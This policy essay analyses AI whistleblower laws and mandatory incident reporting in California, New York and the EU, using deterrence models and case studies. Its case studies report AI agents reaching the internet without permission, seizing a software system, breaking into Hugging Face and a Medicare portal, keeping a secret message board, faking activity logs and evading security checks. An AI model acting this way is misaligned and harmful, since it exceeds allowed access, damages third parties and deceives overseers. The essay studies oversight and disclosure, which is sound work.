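Easier reporting brings in many useless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid rewards to 47 people. An AI regulator would need staff who could tell a real breach from a misunderstanding, and the California Attorney General's office was not set up to assess AI training runs. But a weak tip to an official mainly wastes time, which is less harmful than a weak accusation in a newspaper that can drive away an honest company's customers.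 All four regimes require some reasonable basis for a report, and the EU directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

The trade secret objection is strongest against public disclosure and weaker against confidential reports to officials, although officials can leak and attackers can break into their systems. The present immunity covers only suspected violations of law, so an employee who disclosed a trade secret to explain an AI danger that breaks no law might have no immunity. The Senate bill may not close this gap, since it protects only "lawful" acts of reporting, and a company could argue that disclosing the secret was unlawful.

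Stronger protection may also lead managers to exclude safety researchers from discussions of difficult decisions, since any researcher might go to the Attorney General. SB 53 may make this more tempting, because a company decides which employees are responsible for assessing risk and so has some control over who is covered.

Evidence from other industries is more reassuring. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports from American companies. Companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. This does not prove that the reports prevented trouble, because well-run companies may also be better at encouraging staff to speak up. But a high number of reports does not seem to be a sign of a failing company. According to the SEC, most of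 the insiders it has rewarded first raised their concerns within the company, so a protected route to the authorities need not replace internal discussion and may even give managers a stronger reason to listen.

### What would lift *r* above 0.17

In the basic example, the disclosure probability *r* had to reach about 0.17 to deter a breach. Suppose a breach has a 5% chance of leaking to the public without any help from the law. Let *h* be the chance that at least one employee reports it to an official, and *c* the chance that the official then confirms it and acts in a way that customers and investors can see. Then

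*r* = 0.05 + 0.95 · *h* · *c*,

so *h* · *c* has to be at least about 0.13. The table shows what this requires if six employees know about the breach and each decides independently whether to report it.

| Chance that officials confirm the breach and act publicly (*c*) | Chance needed that someone reports it (*h*) | Chance needed for each of six employees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Impossible | Impossible |
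| 0.2 | 0.63 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 3% |

If officials act publicly on only one report in ten, no amount of protection for employees will deter the breach. If they act publicly on half, six employees are enough to deter it, even if each is fairly reluctant to report. Officials may rarely act because they lack expertise, because the practice is legal or because they prefer to settle the matter in private.

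The number of people the law protects also matters. If *c* is 0.3, and only two of the six are covered employees while the other four stay silent, each of the two has to report with a probability of about 24% instead of 9%. Section 1102.5 also protects the other four when a framework is breached, but that only helps if they know it. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights under its own rules, but does not require the same notice for anyone else.

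Delay raises the required value of *r* further. If every disclosure goes through officials who take two periods to act, the developer keeps its customers' trust in the meantime and discounts the later loss, so *r* has to be about 0.21 instead of 0.17 in the basic example. A lawsuit that took several years would deter a developer even less if it expected the AI race to be over by then.

Nobody knows the real values of *h* and *c*, but California will soon publish a little evidence about *h*. From January 2027, its Attorney General must produce an annual report on disclosures from covered employees. A low total could mean that employees saw few problems or that few dared to report them.

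## Mandatory reporting to regulators and the public

Mandatory reporting laws require companies to disclose certain incidents, whereas whistleblower laws depend on an employee deciding to speak. California, New York and the EU have all passed reporting laws for developers of frontier models. But the developers report to a government office, which shares little of what it learns with the public.

A confidential report passes a private signal from the company to a regulator. This can deter a developer from breaking a promise if the regulator can impose a heavy penalty on its own, but customers, investors and recruits don't see the report and so can't act on it. Two of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are a good test of the reporting rules because published documents show almost day by day who knew what.

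### What each law requires

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The text that the California Legislature passed lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, becomes real and causes harm.
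3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report can be very short. It has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

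*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law define these incidents identically. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But this period starts only when the developer determines that an incident occurred, as Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* explains, so a company can gain time by investigating slowly.

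The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

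| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
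| Confidential | Yes | Probably, as in California | Yes |
| What the public gets | Anonymised annual totals from 2027 | Annual reports from the new office | No routine publication of incident reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's incident rules do not appear to have changed by December 2026. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, but the legislative session was almost over. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. The rules would revive parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

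Newsom's office says SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. But the annual review the law requires covers only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

### When a confidential report is enough

Suppose a developer saves $50 million by leaving out a safeguard it had promised, and the regulator later learns this from an incident report. In California the developer faces a fine of at most $1 million, so it still gains at least $49 million. The EU could fine a company with $40 billion in annual sales up to $1.2 billion. Even a 5% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $60 million, which is more than the developer saved. A confidential report could therefore deter a breach in the EU without any pressure from customers, if officials were willing to impose fines that large.

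In California, most of the deterrence has to come from people other than the regulator, but SB 53 withholds mandatory reports from many of them. As with employees' reports, officials may share these reports within the state and federal governments, but the public cannot obtain them under the public records law.

The low maximum fine also gives a company little reason to report itself. The maximum fine for hiding an incident is $1 million, the same as for breaking a safety framework, and officials may never learn of the incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

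SB 53 is also a way to gather evidence for future laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), and a confidential report can provide that evidence without leading to any penalty. Singer and colleagues add that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Artifactory is a JFrog program that OpenAI's agents were supposed to use only to download software.

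| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices | Some OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test | More OpenAI staff |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory, shuts it down and tells JFrog about the flaw | OpenAI's incident team; JFrog, about the flaw |
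| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder it cannot identify |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who did it |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | The public |
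| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public, including the warnings of May and June |

Hugging Face, the victim, made the first public disclosure. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI worked out its own role partly by luck. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this detail from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

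The warnings stayed private even within OpenAI. The company writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' secret message board was. The public learned of the warnings about three months after the first warning. METR's investigators could not have revealed that first warning because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover May.

### Whether any law required a report

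California officials decided that SB 53 did not require the attack to be reported. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, could apply.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that this was arguable but doubtful. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might just have used every available means to solve their task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

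Evidence published after the hearing makes deception look more likely. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they also evaded automated security checks at both companies. This evidence does not settle the question of catastrophic risk, but it shows a problem with the rule, under which a company must know what its models were trying to do before it has to report anything. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this kind of information.

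The Next Web explains that the EU's reporting duty applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If that model was on the EU market at the time, and the harm was serious enough, OpenAI may have had to report at least that part of the attack. New York's law was not yet in force.

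A lower threshold might have produced a report before the attack. For example, a rule could have required developers to report whenever a model got onto the internet without permission or took control of a company system.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had reached the internet (26 May) | 29 May | 10 June |
| An alert showed agents probing the network (27 June) | 30 June | 12 July |
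| Agents had taken control of Artifactory (5 July) | 8 July | 20 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. All three reports would have been due before then under the shorter deadline, but only the first under the longer one. A report might not have prevented the attack, since officials would have needed to understand it and persuade OpenAI to act. But lawyers and managers would have had to look at what the on-call staff had dismissed.

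### Who knew about the Medicare breach

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to show how slowly the news travelled:

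- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs."
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
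- About 19 September, the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out.

The public seems to have first heard of the breach from the government. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described it in a speech at the United Nations by 24 September. More than three months had passed since the breach. For 29 days of that time, OpenAI's security team had a record of it but had not told the agency. The government's delay was shorter but still considerable.

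SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this breach either. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California by 27 August. The law does not require anyone to warn the victim, so Australia might not have learned of the breach any sooner.

A third incident also became public through outsiders. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local says SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

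### What happened after the disclosures

Officials responded quickly after the Hugging Face attack became public. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Three state lawmakers, from California, New York and Illinois, asked the leading companies to form a safety pact.

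Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review of the Medicare breach. The incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

An investigation is costly for a company, but none of these steps appears to have led to a fine so far. It is also unclear whether many customers or recruits decided against OpenAI.

Most of these officials would have known nothing if OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to California. SB 53 does not provide for sharing reports with the attorney general of Alabama, a member of the public or a foreign government. The officials could act because Hugging Face, OpenAI and journalists had published what they knew.

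### Four ways to publish a report

A regulator that receives a confidential report could publish all of it, publish it after a delay, publish only anonymised totals, or announce only that a named company had filed a report. An example shows how much customers would learn in each case.

Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 20% chance of breaking a safety promise in a given year. A developer that kept its promises has a 10% chance of an incident that it must report, and one that broke them has a 40% chance. Developers always report these incidents, and this year one of them reports one.

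| What customers see | Chance that a developer broke its promise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 for each |
| A total: one report from five developers | 0.21 for each |
| A notice naming the developer that reported | 0.50 for that developer, 0.14 for the others |
| The full report | Close to 0 or 1 for that developer, depending on what happened |

Anonymised totals barely change what customers believe about any one company, so they give customers almost no reason to switch. Lawmakers can still use the totals to see whether incidents are becoming more common. But California's first annual report may leave out the Hugging Face attack, because the state decided that it did not meet the present threshold.

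A notice that names the developer is much more informative than one that doesn't. A 50% chance of a safety problem may not persuade a hospital to drop its supplier, but the hospital can ask the developer what happened, and a refusal to answer would be a warning. Investors could also coordinate, because the notice would be public.

Customers learn the most from full publication, but delaying it weakens the deterrent, just as slow action by officials does. In the basic example, a developer would lose future trust worth 90 if exposed, and a delay of two periods reduces this loss to about 73. For a less patient developer, with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the same delay reduces the loss from 40 to about 26.

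A regulator could publish a notice within days and the details once the company had fixed the problem. OpenAI did roughly this voluntarily. It admitted responsibility a day after linking the attack to its agents, and published a 37-page technical report 36 days later. This suggests such a schedule is practical even for a complicated incident, though OpenAI itself chose what to include.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

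A reporting duty that begins when a company discovers an incident can penalize companies that look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. A careful developer may also file more reports than a careless one, so customers who only counted the notices naming each company could punish the more careful one.

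Suppose a developer loses 10 if it finds and reports an incident. If it doesn't look, outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the incident, in which case the developer loses *L*. Ignoring the cost of the search and the benefit of fixing the problem, the developer is better off looking only if 0.1 × *L* is more than 10, so *L* must be above 100. If the law reduced the loss from a prompt report to 2, *L* would only have to be above 20.

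Regulators can therefore encourage companies to look for problems by treating reported incidents leniently and hidden ones harshly. In American aviation, for example, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, but that would stop customers from learning which company had a problem.

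The other remedy is to require companies to assess risks. SB 53 makes large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but a company that makes no assessments has nothing to report. The law partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe in a framework how they assess such risks, and to follow that framework. But developers write their own frameworks, so Arnold and Llerena want the law to set minimum requirements for assessments.

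### Narrow thresholds

A company's lawyers will usually read a reporting rule narrowly, and SB 53's fourth category contains several conditions they could dispute. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an incident is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous area such as hacking or biology, or shows that a safeguard failed. They also want officials to be able to adjust the rules as the technology changes. New York's new office can issue regulations, which may help, but the state's law starts with the same narrow definition.

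OpenAI's proposal for California would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would probably both count. The warnings of May and June might not, because most of the activity involved took place within OpenAI's own systems.

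OpenAI published the proposal nine days after its security team recorded the Medicare breach, and told Australia about the breach 20 days later. The staff who wrote the proposal may not have known about it, but the episode is a good argument for making such reports compulsory.

Low reporting thresholds can also overwhelm officials with trivial reports, since AI models often cheat on tests in harmless ways. Officials could ask developers for a few lines about minor incidents and a full account only of serious ones. They would also need the power to demand more detail when a short report worried them.

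### Details that could help attackers

OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory. If OpenAI had published the flaws before JFrog fixed them, criminals could have used them against other companies. SB 53 gives this danger as a reason for keeping reports confidential.

Giving notice first and publishing technical details later avoids much of the risk of disclosure. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July and published technical details in late August, after helping JFrog test its fixes. It also did not name one organisation whose service the agents had misused. A notice that a company had lost control of its agents for a week would not have helped anyone repeat the attack.

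SB 53 already has a sensible rule for redacting documents that developers must publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as possible, say what kind of information it removed and why. California could apply the same rule to incident reports and publish them with redactions.

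### Federal audits and the Paris Call

The transparency and audit sections of the draft Great American AI Act would have replaced parts of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill drawn from it, also proposes transparency and audit provisions, but neither bill is law.

An auditor with access to a company's records could find incidents that the company overlooked or decided not to report. Customers would benefit only if they could read the findings or at least learn that the auditor had objected to something. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required annual outside audits, and its author, Scott Wiener, believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

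However, the federal draft's three-year ban on state rules for AI development could have stopped California from extending its incident rules to models in training.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, depends on voluntary compliance. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

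Such alerts could help signatories, including governments and rival developers, respond together to the same warning. A company could also warn a foreign government directly, which SB 53 does not require. But the Call sets no deadline, so a company that waited 29 days to warn a government, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, could still say it had kept its commitment.
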